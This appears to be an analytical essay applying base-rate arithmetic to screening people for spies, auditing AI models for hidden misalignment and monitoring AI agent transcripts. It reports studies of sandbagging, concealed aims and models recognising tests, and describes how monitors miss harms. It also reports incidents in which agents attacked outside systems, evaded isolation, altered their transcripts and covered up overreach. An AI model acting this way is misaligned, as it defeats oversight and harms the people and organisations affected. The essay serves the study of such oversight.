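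Whether the tests discourage future leaks is a separate question. Most officials would probably prefer not to take one, and the threat alone can put pressure on them. The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, furious about a leak, shouted at the acting chairman of the Joint Chiefs and threatened to hook him up to a polygraph, though the admiral never took a test. But several dozen people took the test and nobody failed, and the committee thought news like that would make people fear it less.

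### Relying less on finding the disloyal

An agency can also limit the damage from spies it has not identified. The Hamre commission recommended changes of this kind at the Energy Department's laboratories, and Fienberg's committee wrote that any policy that reduced reliance on employee screening "should be welcomed". The committee argued that the weaker the methods of detecting deception are, the more an agency needs to control access to secrets, monitor how people use it and investigate threats.

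In the agency with 10 spies, where a missed spy is 260 times as bad as a false suspicion, the committee's hypothetical test reduces total harm by at most about 37 percent. Cutting the damage each spy can do by 38 percent would reduce harm slightly more, without putting any loyal employee under suspicion. If spies were as rare as 1 in 28,000, even the friendly threshold would do more harm than good, but limits on access would still reduce the damage any spy did.

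Limits on access also slow down everyone's work, including that of people who need to share information. Monitoring brings back the base-rate problem if the agency uses it to pick out suspects, as the FBI did with unusual movements of data. A limit on access doesn't require anyone to judge who is loyal. If the FBI had restricted the computer records of its hunt for a spy to the people working on the case, Robert Hanssen could not have read them there, even though nobody suspected him.

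## Testing whether an AI model is disloyal

AI developers, like agencies screening their staff, now want to know whether a model has hidden aims that work against the people who built it or use it. Before releasing a model, they may run an *alignment audit*. The auditors, who can be people or other AI systems, question the model, give it tasks and chances to misbehave, and sometimes examine its internal workings. Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it has aims its developers did not intend. Here, a disloyal model is a misaligned one that also hides those aims.

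### What a base rate means for one model

A base rate such as one spy per 1,000 employees describes a group of people, some loyal and some not. AI models don't form such a group, because a few companies build the most capable ones and every copy of a model runs on the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. If a company puts 10,000 copies of a model to work, either all of them have the hidden aim or none does.

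The base rate therefore becomes a *prior*, which is someone's estimate, before the audit, of how likely this model is to be disloyal. Bayes' rule works the same way with a prior as with a base rate found by counting, but two people can hold different priors without either having made a counting error.

Earlier models help only a little in estimating how often models are disloyal. If developers had released 50 similar models and all were loyal, the rule of three would put the rate of disloyalty below about 6 percent. But developers could know that all 50 were loyal only if they already had an audit that never missed a disloyal model.

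Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows what evidence a developer can use instead. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to a limited set of customers. Anthropic argued that if earlier Claude models had consistent hostile goals, heavy use would have produced warning signs. None had appeared, so Anthropic reasoned that a model trained in a similar way should be similarly safe. Its researchers had also deliberately trained misaligned models, and found that small changes to the usual training did not readily make a model subtly disloyal.

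Anthropic gave the argument from earlier models less weight than before, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than previous releases had been. The experiments had used much weaker models. A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still start from a higher prior, because none of them gives the rate of disloyalty among AI models.

### How far one audit moves the odds

Suppose an audit flags 90 percent of disloyal models and 5 percent of loyal ones. Failing the audit then multiplies the odds that a model is disloyal by 0.90/0.05, or 18. Passing it divides those odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

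| Chance of disloyalty before the audit | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1.8 percent | 0.01 percent |
| 1 percent | 15 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 82 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 95 percent | 9.5 percent |

If the model fails the audit, an engineer who initially thought it had a 1 percent chance of being disloyal will think the alarm is probably false, while a colleague who started at 20 percent will think the model is probably disloyal. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result. The failure multiplies each person's odds by 18, so the colleague's odds are still about 25 times the engineer's.

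More evidence can still lead them to the same decision. If the model fails a second, independent audit, the engineer's estimate would rise to 77 percent and the colleague's to 99 percent, and both would probably hold the model back. But the two may also disagree about the audit. If the colleague thinks it would catch only 30 percent of disloyal models, a pass lowers the colleague's estimate only from 20 percent to about 16 percent.

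### Testing the same model many times

In some ways a model is much easier to test than a person. An auditor can ask thousands of questions, each to a fresh copy that remembers none of the others. Researchers can also read the numbers inside the model as it works. And they can train a model to be disloyal and count how often a test succeeds on it, which Fienberg's committee could never do with real spies.

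However, repeated tests of one model all use the same weights, so a weakness in the audit can recur every time, much as a frightened employee may fail every polygraph. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, for example, and others expressed scepticism about specific AI regulations.

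An auditing agent, run by the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and ended with ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The audit succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to give way to users who are wrong in 17 of 64. For one of the models sceptical of regulation, it succeeded once in 16 runs. Repeating the audit would add little for the first behaviour and would often fail to find the last. If every run had an independent 35.5 percent chance of success, four runs would be enough to find 83 percent of the behaviours.

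Changing the method helped more than repeating it might have. Tools that generated many varied prompts found the scepticism about regulation in 15 of 16 runs on that model. The best tool raised the overall success rate to 58.0 percent, but the average across all the tools was 22.2 percent on the hardest group of models.

### Blind audits of planted disloyalty

Every model in AuditBench had something to find, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate and can't show how likely a model that fails is to be disloyal. It does limit how much a pass can lower the odds of disloyalty, because a pass multiplies those odds by at least the share of disloyal models that the audit misses. Even if the agent never accused a sound model, one clean run with the best tool would lower a 20 percent prior probability of disloyalty only to 9.5 percent. At the agent's success rate on the hardest models, it would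 fall only to 16 percent. Longer audits by stronger agents might do better.

An earlier audit game in 2025 had the same gap. Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, but no team had to recognize that a model had no hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could tell sound models from ones that sandbag, or conceal their true abilities. A model might do this so that its developers underestimate how dangerous it is. At the UK government's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. To confuse the auditors, the team gave two of the three sound models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditing team, which didn't know which models were which, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers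 without training the models, and then another 80 with training allowed.

| | Sandbaggers flagged | Sound models flagged | Models judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

In the first phase, the auditors were confident that only one of the five models should be deployed, and that model was a sandbagger. If the other four count as flagged, the auditors flagged all three sound models and one of the two sandbaggers. Taken literally, this gives a flag a likelihood ratio of 0.5, so it should have halved the odds that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues say that there were too few models to estimate rates, and the other team had set out to cause false alarms. Even if the auditors had cleared all three sound models, they could have been 95 percent confident only that their false-positive rate was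 below 63 percent.

Auditors can also judge a model by the work it produces. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an expert human researcher playing the disloyal AI. The researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions that reached false conclusions. Then 25 auditors, with AI assistance and up to 90 minutes per project, judged whether the projects they saw were sabotaged.

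The auditors' A was 0.59, and the confidence interval included 0.5, so they may have done no better than guessing. At one threshold they flagged 51 percent of the sabotaged projects and 31 percent of the honest ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If the probability of sabotage was 20 percent before the audit, a flag would raise it to 29 percent and a pass would lower it to 15 percent. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1 percent of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6 percent of flagged projects would be.

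They had also told the auditors that half of the projects were sabotaged. Auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might flag fewer projects, as airport screeners do when threats are rare, and so miss more sabotage.

AI auditors did somewhat better than the human auditors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached an A of 0.74 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.73, although neither could run experiments as the humans could. With so few projects, their lead over the humans could be chance. An A of 0.74 is also low by the standards of Fienberg's committee. On the committee's curves, if 1 percent of models were disloyal, a test of that quality that caught 80 percent of them would flag between 45 and 63 loyal models for each disloyal one it caught.

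### Reading a model's activations

An auditor with access to a model can read its *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small program that learns from labelled examples to recognise a pattern in activations, such as the one that accompanies a lie.

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents at work, some of which had falsified something. For falsification, the probe's A was 0.979, well above the medians of 0.86 and 0.89 that Fienberg's committee found for the polygraph. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns (single steps in a record), the probe caught 56.8 percent of the records with falsification, but it caught only 18.9 percent with the threshold set to flag 1 percent.

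| False-positive rate | Share caught | Share the equal-variance model predicts | Chance of disloyalty after a fail, from 1 percent | After a fail, from 20 percent | After a pass, from 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 56.8 percent | 79 percent | 22 percent | 88 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 18.9 percent | 71 percent | 16 percent | 83 percent | 17 percent |

The last three columns treat the published rates as if they applied to a verdict on a whole model. Under the equal-variance model, a stricter threshold should make a failed test stronger evidence of disloyalty. But the likelihood ratio fell from 28 to 19, because the probe lost most of its detections while its false alarms only halved. An auditor who knew only that A was 0.979 would have expected nearly four times as many detections at the stricter threshold as the probe made.

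The published rates also make the probe look more reliable than it is, because the false-positive rate counts single turns while the detection rate counts whole records. If a record has 20 turns and the auditor flags it when any turn sets off the probe, a 2 percent rate per turn becomes about 33 percent per record, assuming the turns are independent. The likelihood ratio falls from 28 to 1.7. An audit of a whole model includes far more turns, so the auditor has to compare how often the probe goes off with how often it does for models known to be sound.

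In the test on Google's Gemini model, the researchers took records Gemini had produced, replayed them through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The probe was therefore picking up signs of falsification in the records, which a careful liar might not leave.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that most earlier probes learned to detect only a narrow class of deception, and that another 2026 study found that probes didn't work on a model with a hidden goal. It suggests that a general lie detector would need more flexible probes and more varied training examples. In the sandbagging game, probes gave better evidence than reading the models' answers, but double negatives set off false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

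Other detectors look for the planted behaviour itself. The one in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) separated all eight models with *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, from a harmless comparison. Because the sample was so small, we can be 95 percent confident only that the method misses fewer than about 31 percent of such models. The detector also helps identify the trigger. For a model that misbehaved when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, it also gave high scores to ordinary mentions of Harry Potter and to obsessions with other fictional franchises. Unlike a failed polygraph, these scores would show an investigator roughly where to look.

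### Whether planted disloyalty resembles the real kind

All these sensitivities come from tests on models that researchers made disloyal. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be too easy to catch, because brief training on a narrow behaviour leaves traces that might be absent if disloyalty arose during ordinary training.

Some test models may also lack the behaviour planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, and the detection method worked on all of them.

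If the researchers had skipped the check and the method had found nothing in the other six models, its measured sensitivity would have been 54 percent instead of 100 percent, and some of the apparent misses would have been models with little to find. But the check also leaves only models that show the behaviour readily, so it would have excluded a real traitor that misbehaved one time in 100.

A model may also behave disloyally without having a disloyal aim. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that for many trained test models, it is hard to rule out that they have only learned to give certain answers to certain inputs. The makers of one set of sandbagging models said that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A probe for deliberate deception might find nothing in such a model but work on a real schemer, or flag such a model but fail on a real schemer.

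*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a planted model should reliably show the behaviour and keep the original model's abilities. It also covers whether the model's reasoning and activations remain natural. For the 2025 game with four teams, the only published measurement it lists is of the behaviour. Sensitivity figures from planted models are useful for comparing audits, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an audit would catch a model that became disloyal by accident.

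### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a spy taking a polygraph, a model may have to work out whether it is in an audit, and many can. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which the best of nine leading models distinguished tests from real use with an A of up to 0.83. The figure was 0.95 in tasks where the AI acts as an agent. The models were asked directly, so these results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it would then behave differently.

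Under the equal-variance model, an A of 0.95 means an AI model could correctly classify about 88 percent of tests and 88 percent of real situations. If a disloyal model behaved well whenever it thought it was being tested, an audit with a single scenario would catch it about 11 percent of the time instead of 90. A pass would then lower a 20 percent prior probability of disloyalty only to 19 percent.

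If its mistakes were independent, the model would recognise all 20 scenarios as tests only 7 percent of the time. But scenarios written by the same auditors may share signs that they are tests, so the mistakes may not be independent. A cautious model could also treat every doubtful case as a test, though it would then pass up some real chances to do harm.

Auditors can't rely on models to say when they suspect a test. *EvalDetectBench* treats such remarks as a lower bound on how often models recognize tests, since models that don't write out their reasoning say they are being tested less than 1 percent of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it examined distinguished tests from real use somewhere in their internal activations. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often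 said it was being tested.

### What Anthropic concludes from clean audits

Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview found one important warning sign. The model sometimes took excessive measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, appeared to cover up having done so. All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model. Anthropic concluded that the model had no significant consistent misaligned goals and that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

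That conclusion depends on how likely a disloyal model would be to fail. Anthropic therefore tested whether Mythos Preview could keep a secret. It told the model never to reveal a password, and a second AI system tried to extract the password over long conversations. Neither Mythos Preview nor the other recent Claude models could reliably keep it secret. Anthropic took this as moderate evidence that the model could not have hidden a hostile aim throughout the audit. A model that wanted to look harmless might give up the password on purpose. Anthropic thought this unlikely, though it was surprised that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had kept the secret better.

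Anthropic dealt with the possibility that the model would recognise tests mainly by monitoring its own staff's real use of the model. It also suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising tests. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but its rates of deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that this method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real.

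Anthropic also distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, where a model pursues hostile aims in most of what it does, from *context-dependent* misalignment, where it does so only in certain situations. It considers audits better evidence against the coherent kind. Suppose a developer gives each kind a 10 percent prior, and the audit catches 90 percent of coherent cases but only 20 percent of context-dependent ones. If the model passes, the chance of coherent misalignment falls to about 1 percent, while the chance of context-dependent misalignment is still about 9 percent.

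Readers can't tell from a phrase such as "very low" how much of the confidence comes from the audit. Take "very low" to mean below 1 in 1,000, and consider the audit that catches 90 percent of disloyal models and flags 5 percent of loyal ones. A pass justifies the phrase only for someone who put the probability of disloyalty below about 1 percent before the audit.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* judged the risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, accepted this conclusion but thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

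Later disclosures showed that the record behind these judgments was incomplete. In an assessment, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only in August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. The fourth incident happened in January, before the February report, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

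The incidents don't prove a hidden aim. The January incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's remark about public use. But that incident went unnoticed for about seven months, so a record without known incidents is weaker evidence than it looks.

Anthropic later reached similar conclusions. In June it rated the overall alignment risk from its new models as low, but noted that making one of them, Claude Fable 5, generally available had created new ways for harm to arise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported no new concerning alignment properties.

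### What a false alarm costs

A developer audits so few models that it will have few false alarms and can investigate each one thoroughly. If it audits ten loyal models a year and wrongly fails 5 percent of them, it will average one false alarm every two years, while the agency with 10,000 employees had about 500 from a single round of screening.

But each false alarm might lead the developer to delay a release, retrain the model or discard it, losing the money spent on training and whatever users would have gained. Developers also hold models back for other reasons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plans to release its stronger internal model, and that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Neither case is known to be a false alarm about loyalty.

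The decision rule for spies also applies to a single model. If releasing a disloyal model is 100 times as bad as holding back a loyal one, a developer should release a model only when the odds of disloyalty are below 1 to 100. With a 1 percent prior, the developer should release a model that passes the audit, since the odds are then about 1 to 940, and hold back one that fails, since they are 2 to 11. With a 20 percent prior, the developer should hold the model back whatever the result, because even a pass leaves the odds at about 1 to 38.

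A company can retrain a model without determining whether it was disloyal, which may make retraining seem like an easy solution. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so it worked better as a remedy than as a test.

Retraining against other kinds of disloyalty is riskier, because a model may learn only to pass the audit. Suppose a failed model has an 82 percent chance of being disloyal, and retraining cures half of disloyal models and teaches the rest to pass. If the model passes a second audit, it still has about a 40 percent chance of being disloyal. A developer who allowed for the cures but counted the pass as fresh evidence, dividing the odds by 9.5, would put the chance at about 7 percent.

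## Finding rare disloyal acts by AI agents

An audit evaluates a model as a whole, but once the model is in use, its developer can also judge each of its actions. Many models now work as *agents*, which carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Each task produces a *transcript*, a record of what the agent read, wrote and did. A *monitor*, often another AI model, can score every transcript for signs of a harmful act.

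Here the base rate is the share of transcripts that contain a harmful act. Like the base rate for employees, and unlike the prior for a single model, it is a frequency. Monitors assess what an agent does rather than why, so a harmful act means any serious act that the people in charge of the agent did not authorise and would have stopped, whether the agent had a hidden aim or merely overstepped.

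### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Programs that search computer logs for break-ins have the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logged about a million records a day from a few dozen computers and a couple of dozen users. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so about 20 of the million records came from intruders. A single security officer, probably with other duties, had to respond to the alarms.

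Putting that base rate of 0.002 percent into Bayes' rule gives

share of alarms that are real = 0.00002s / (0.00002s + 0.99998f)

where s is again the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so the site had 100,000 events a day.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, if the program catches every intrusion | If it catches 70 percent |
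|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 percent | 1.4 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17 percent | 12 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67 percent | 58 percent |

Axelsson concluded that a useful intrusion-detection program could raise only about one false alarm per 100,000 events. Lowering the false-alarm rate helped far more than catching more intrusions. He doubted that even programs with fixed rules about forbidden behaviour, which people thought the least prone to false alarms, could reach that rate and still catch half of the intrusions. He also thought that an officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to check.

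Axelsson expected the base-rate problem to get worse, since faster computers would log more records without attracting proportionately more intruders. That may not hold for AI agents, because they produce both the ordinary transcripts and the harmful ones, whereas Axelsson's intruders were separate from the users who filled the logs. Doubling the number of agents could double both kinds of transcript and leave the base rate unchanged.

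### A million transcripts

Suppose a developer's agents produce a million transcripts, 100 of which contain a harmful act. A monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful transcripts and 1 percent of the others. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

This monitor is far better than the polygraph. An alarm multiplies the odds of a harmful act by 95, compared with 5 for a failed polygraph at the suspicious threshold. In the equal-variance model, the monitor's A would be about 0.998. But at ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 1,700 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless transcripts.

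A developer can at least test whether a monitor meets that standard. By the rule of three, showing that it does would take about 32,000 harmless transcripts without a false alarm. Few agencies have that many employees to test, but a busy developer can easily collect that many transcripts. At this base rate, about three transcripts in a sample that size would be harmful, so someone would have to read the flagged ones to tell correct detections from false alarms.

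### How monitors perform when harmful acts are rare

Published tests of monitors seldom use realistic base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that search agents' records for attacks or abnormal behaviour. Bad cases made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test data, and no evaluation varied the share.

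They then tested detectors of *hijacked* agents, which follow instructions that an attacker planted in something they read. A hijacked agent resembles a deceived employee more than a spy, but the arithmetic is the same. One detector used the tools the agent had called and features such as session length. Its A was 0.879, close to the 0.90 of the committee's hypothetical polygraph. With the threshold set to catch about 80 percent of attacks, it flagged 77 percent of the hijacked sessions and 19 percent of the harmless ones. It would raise 12.2 false alarms for each true one if 2 percent of sessions were hijacked, and about 250 if 0.1 percent were.

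The result also depended on which harmless sessions the detector saw. It flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless sessions but 39 percent of those that resembled attacks. If 2 percent of sessions are hijacked, the detector raises 7.5 false alarms for every attack it catches when all the harmless sessions are ordinary, and about 25 when they all resemble attacks. The ratio would rise as much if attacks became less than a third as common. A false-positive rate measured on one company's routine work may therefore be badly wrong for another company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate things. Unfamiliar tools had a larger effect. Hiding all the tool names from the detector raised its false-positive rate from 19 to 66 percent.

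Some detectors looked nearly perfect for the wrong reasons. One that read the full text of each session reached an A of 0.999 on computer-generated sessions, but the hijacked and harmless sessions in that set differed in trivial ways. For example, the string "2026" appeared in 74 percent of the ordinary harmless sessions used for training and in under 5 percent of the hijacked ones. On sessions from a different collection, the same detector's A was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Axelsson suspected a similar problem in a 1998 evaluation of intrusion detectors, because the detectors' developers had already seen data very similar to the test data.

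AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, generalized better to new data. It uses an AI model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as that model, it would raise about 2 false alarms per true alarm on one collection of sessions and about 17 on the other, if 2 percent of sessions in each were hijacked.

Monitors can also look for harm in what a model tells its users. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, had AI models judge individual chatbot answers, half of which covertly steered the reader, such as towards a product or a political view. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did well when the researchers described the kind of steering to look for. When it looked for answers that refused legitimate questions out of exaggerated caution, 82 percent of its flags were right. If 5 percent of answers were of that kind, only about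 19 percent of its flags would be right at the same error rates.

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Without a description of the steering, OpenAI's o3 flagged 48 percent of the answers that steered the reader and 3 percent of the others, while Claude Opus 4 flagged 98 percent and 66 percent. If 1 percent of answers steered the reader, o3 would raise about 6 false alarms for each steering answer it caught, and Opus 4 about 67. Yet in the equal-variance model both have an A of roughly 0.9. They differ mainly in their thresholds, and o3's stricter threshold suits rare cases better.

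Srivastav and colleagues conclude that more capable models do not close the gap, because GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-4.1 on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and precision. But they calculated F1 on data in which half of the answers were manipulative. GPT-5.4 caught 73 percent of the manipulative answers, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4.1, and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others, compared with 19 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, GPT-4.1 would raise about 24 false alarms for each true one, and GPT-5.4 about 14. Both figures are high, and real steering is probably subtler than the overt examples in the experiment.

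Shenoy and colleagues tested auditors of AI research. At the same base rate of 1 percent, only about 1.6 percent of those auditors' flags would be correct, or about 60 false alarms for every true one.

### A second review for every alarm

Fienberg's committee could find no follow-up test, comparable to a biopsy, for people who failed the polygraph. Flagged transcripts can get a follow-up test, because a slower and more expensive AI model can reread each one. Suppose this model confirms 90 percent of the true alarms in the million-transcript example and 1 percent of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a few people could check in a week.

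This is serial testing, and it saves money in the usual way. If the second review costs 100 times as much as the first, using it only on alarms roughly doubles the total bill, while using it on every transcript would multiply the bill by about 100. As usual with serial testing, the second reviewer may repeat the first monitor's mistakes. If it repeats a fifth of the false alarms, 2,000 remain.

Anthropic uses a sequence of this kind in Claude Code, its programming agent. In "auto mode", AI classifiers approve or block the agent's actions so that the user does not have to. Anthropic built the mode after logging cases in which agents had gone too far, such as deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction. It described these agents as overeager rather than disloyal.

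gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's measurements. On 10,000 actions from real use, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5 percent and the two stages together 0.4 percent. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the share of misses rose from 6.6 percent after the first stage to 17 percent after both. On 1,000 invented cases of data theft, it rose from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. On the real cases, then, the second stage removed about 95 percent of the false alarms and lost about 11 percent of the catches. The likelihood ratio of a flag went from 11 to about 208.

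| Monitor | Harmful cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | False alarms per true one if 1 case in 50 is harmful | If 1 in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on tool use | 77 percent | 19 percent | 12 | 2,500 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its better collection | 88 percent | 3.8 percent | 2.1 | 430 |
| GPT-4.1, not told what to look for | 80 percent | 19 percent | 12 | 2,400 |
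| o3, not told what to look for | 48 percent | 3 percent | 3.1 | 620 |
| Auto mode, first stage | 93 percent | 8.5 percent | 4.5 | 910 |
| Auto mode, both stages | 83 percent | 0.4 percent | 0.2 | 48 |

The monitors can't be ranked from these rows, because a case is a whole session for the first two, a single answer for the next two and a single action for auto mode. Under auto mode, an agent that takes 100 harmless actions in a session has about a 33 percent chance of being wrongly blocked at least once, if the errors are independent. Even with two stages, auto mode's false-positive rate is 400 times the rate Axelsson thought necessary.

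The 17 percent figure is based on about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test with different cases and much worse results. Across 128 scenarios built from routine maintenance jobs, auto mode missed 81 percent of the harmful actions and blocked 19.8 percent of the harmless ones. At those rates, a block is no evidence that an action is harmful, because auto mode blocked harmless actions about as often as harmful ones. The test's designers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage an action could do, and an AI model did most of the labelling. The scenarios are unlikely to resemble everyday use, though the cases that matter most may not resemble it either.

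In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most subscribers. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes how the company had a model grade the severity of sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June, from 0 for a reversible change to a scratch file to 10 for permanent harm to a whole company. Anthropic concluded that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than asking users to approve each step. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that people soon tire of clicking "OK", but pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11 percent of the cases. The true share may be higher, because the study left out whatever the safety systems missed.

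Thorough reviews can also be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of AI processing on some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, reviewing the 10,094 alarms in the earlier example would cost about $3 million. However, those transcripts were extremely long, and the total included experiments that an ordinary review would not need.

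### Checking what the agent did

Unlike a failed polygraph, an alarm about an agent usually points to a particular act. If a monitor reports that an agent deleted a database, someone can check whether the database is still there. A developer can also often establish that an agent never sent a certain file, which ends the suspicion. A false alarm about an agent wastes some computing and perhaps interrupts a task, whereas one about a person can take a year of their career, so the cost rule allows a much lower threshold for raising alarms about agents.

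Other records can also reveal an act that no monitor flagged. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which some agents acted against real people and organisations. No monitor was watching the agents as they worked. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems, stopped the tests within about an hour, and then reviewed every run with automated scans and expert readers. Network records make a good second test because they do not depend on how a monitor interprets the agent's words.

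Transcripts are less dependable. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though the changes appeared to be small. Its automated search missed some alterations that it had found by other means. The results also depended on the reviewers' criteria. One automated count found that at least 20 percent of the agents had shown clear interest in altering their records, while looser criteria gave about 50 percent.

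### How rare harmful acts were in 2026

Axelsson's two intrusions in 100,000 events were an assumption. The incidents of 2026 give some actual counts for AI agents, and they differ enormously.

| Group of agents | Harmful cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, first search | 3 incidents in about 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 47,000 |
| AISI's test, all seven models | 10 of 122 runs | 8 percent |
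| AISI's test, Claude Mythos 5 only | 9 of 43 runs | 21 percent |
| AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 of 35 runs | 3 percent |
| AISI's test, the other five models | 0 of 44 runs | probably below 7 percent |
| OpenAI agents that used a shared message board | about 700 of 1,200 | 58 percent |
| OpenAI agents already active on the board before the attack | over 90 percent of 533 | over 90 percent |

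In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. That is more than half of the agents that exchanged messages, but about 2 percent of all the agents if OpenAI launched, for example, 30,000.

None of these rates describes ordinary use. AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and OpenAI's agents were also taking a hacking test. In both cases, some agents could not complete their tasks by legitimate means, or believed they could not. They seem to have acted to get a passing score or finish the task, and showed no sign of a lasting grudge against their developers. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases of agents going against what their users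 wanted, escaping from tests or falsifying results. Like the lists of known American spies, that count has no denominator, so it gives no base rate.

Even so, no single monitor threshold can be right for all of these situations. By the cost rule, if a missed act and a false alarm were equally bad, the threshold should require a likelihood ratio of about 47,000 at the lowest rate in the table and about 11 at AISI's overall rate. A developer that knows which tasks are broken or impossible could watch those more closely, just as an agency can narrow the group it tests.

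### Why harmful acts cluster

The calculation for the million transcripts assumes that each one independently has the same small chance of harm. Independence is a reasonable approximation for employees, because one person's decision to spy usually has little to do with a colleague's. But copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that leads one copy to overstep will probably lead many others to do the same. Agents can also influence each other. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. On OpenAI's message board, agents shared methods and assigned each other work.

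A base rate is hard to estimate when harmful acts come in clusters. If AISI's 122 runs were independent, 10 harmful ones would put the underlying rate between about 4 and 15 percent. But AISI says the 19 actions in those runs arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. If the ten runs came from only two independent starts, the rate at which such behaviour begins could range from under half a percent to about 6 percent. For the same reason, a long quiet period is weak evidence of a low base rate. A developer whose agents cause 100 harmful acts in a single week every two years will usually measure a base rate of zero.

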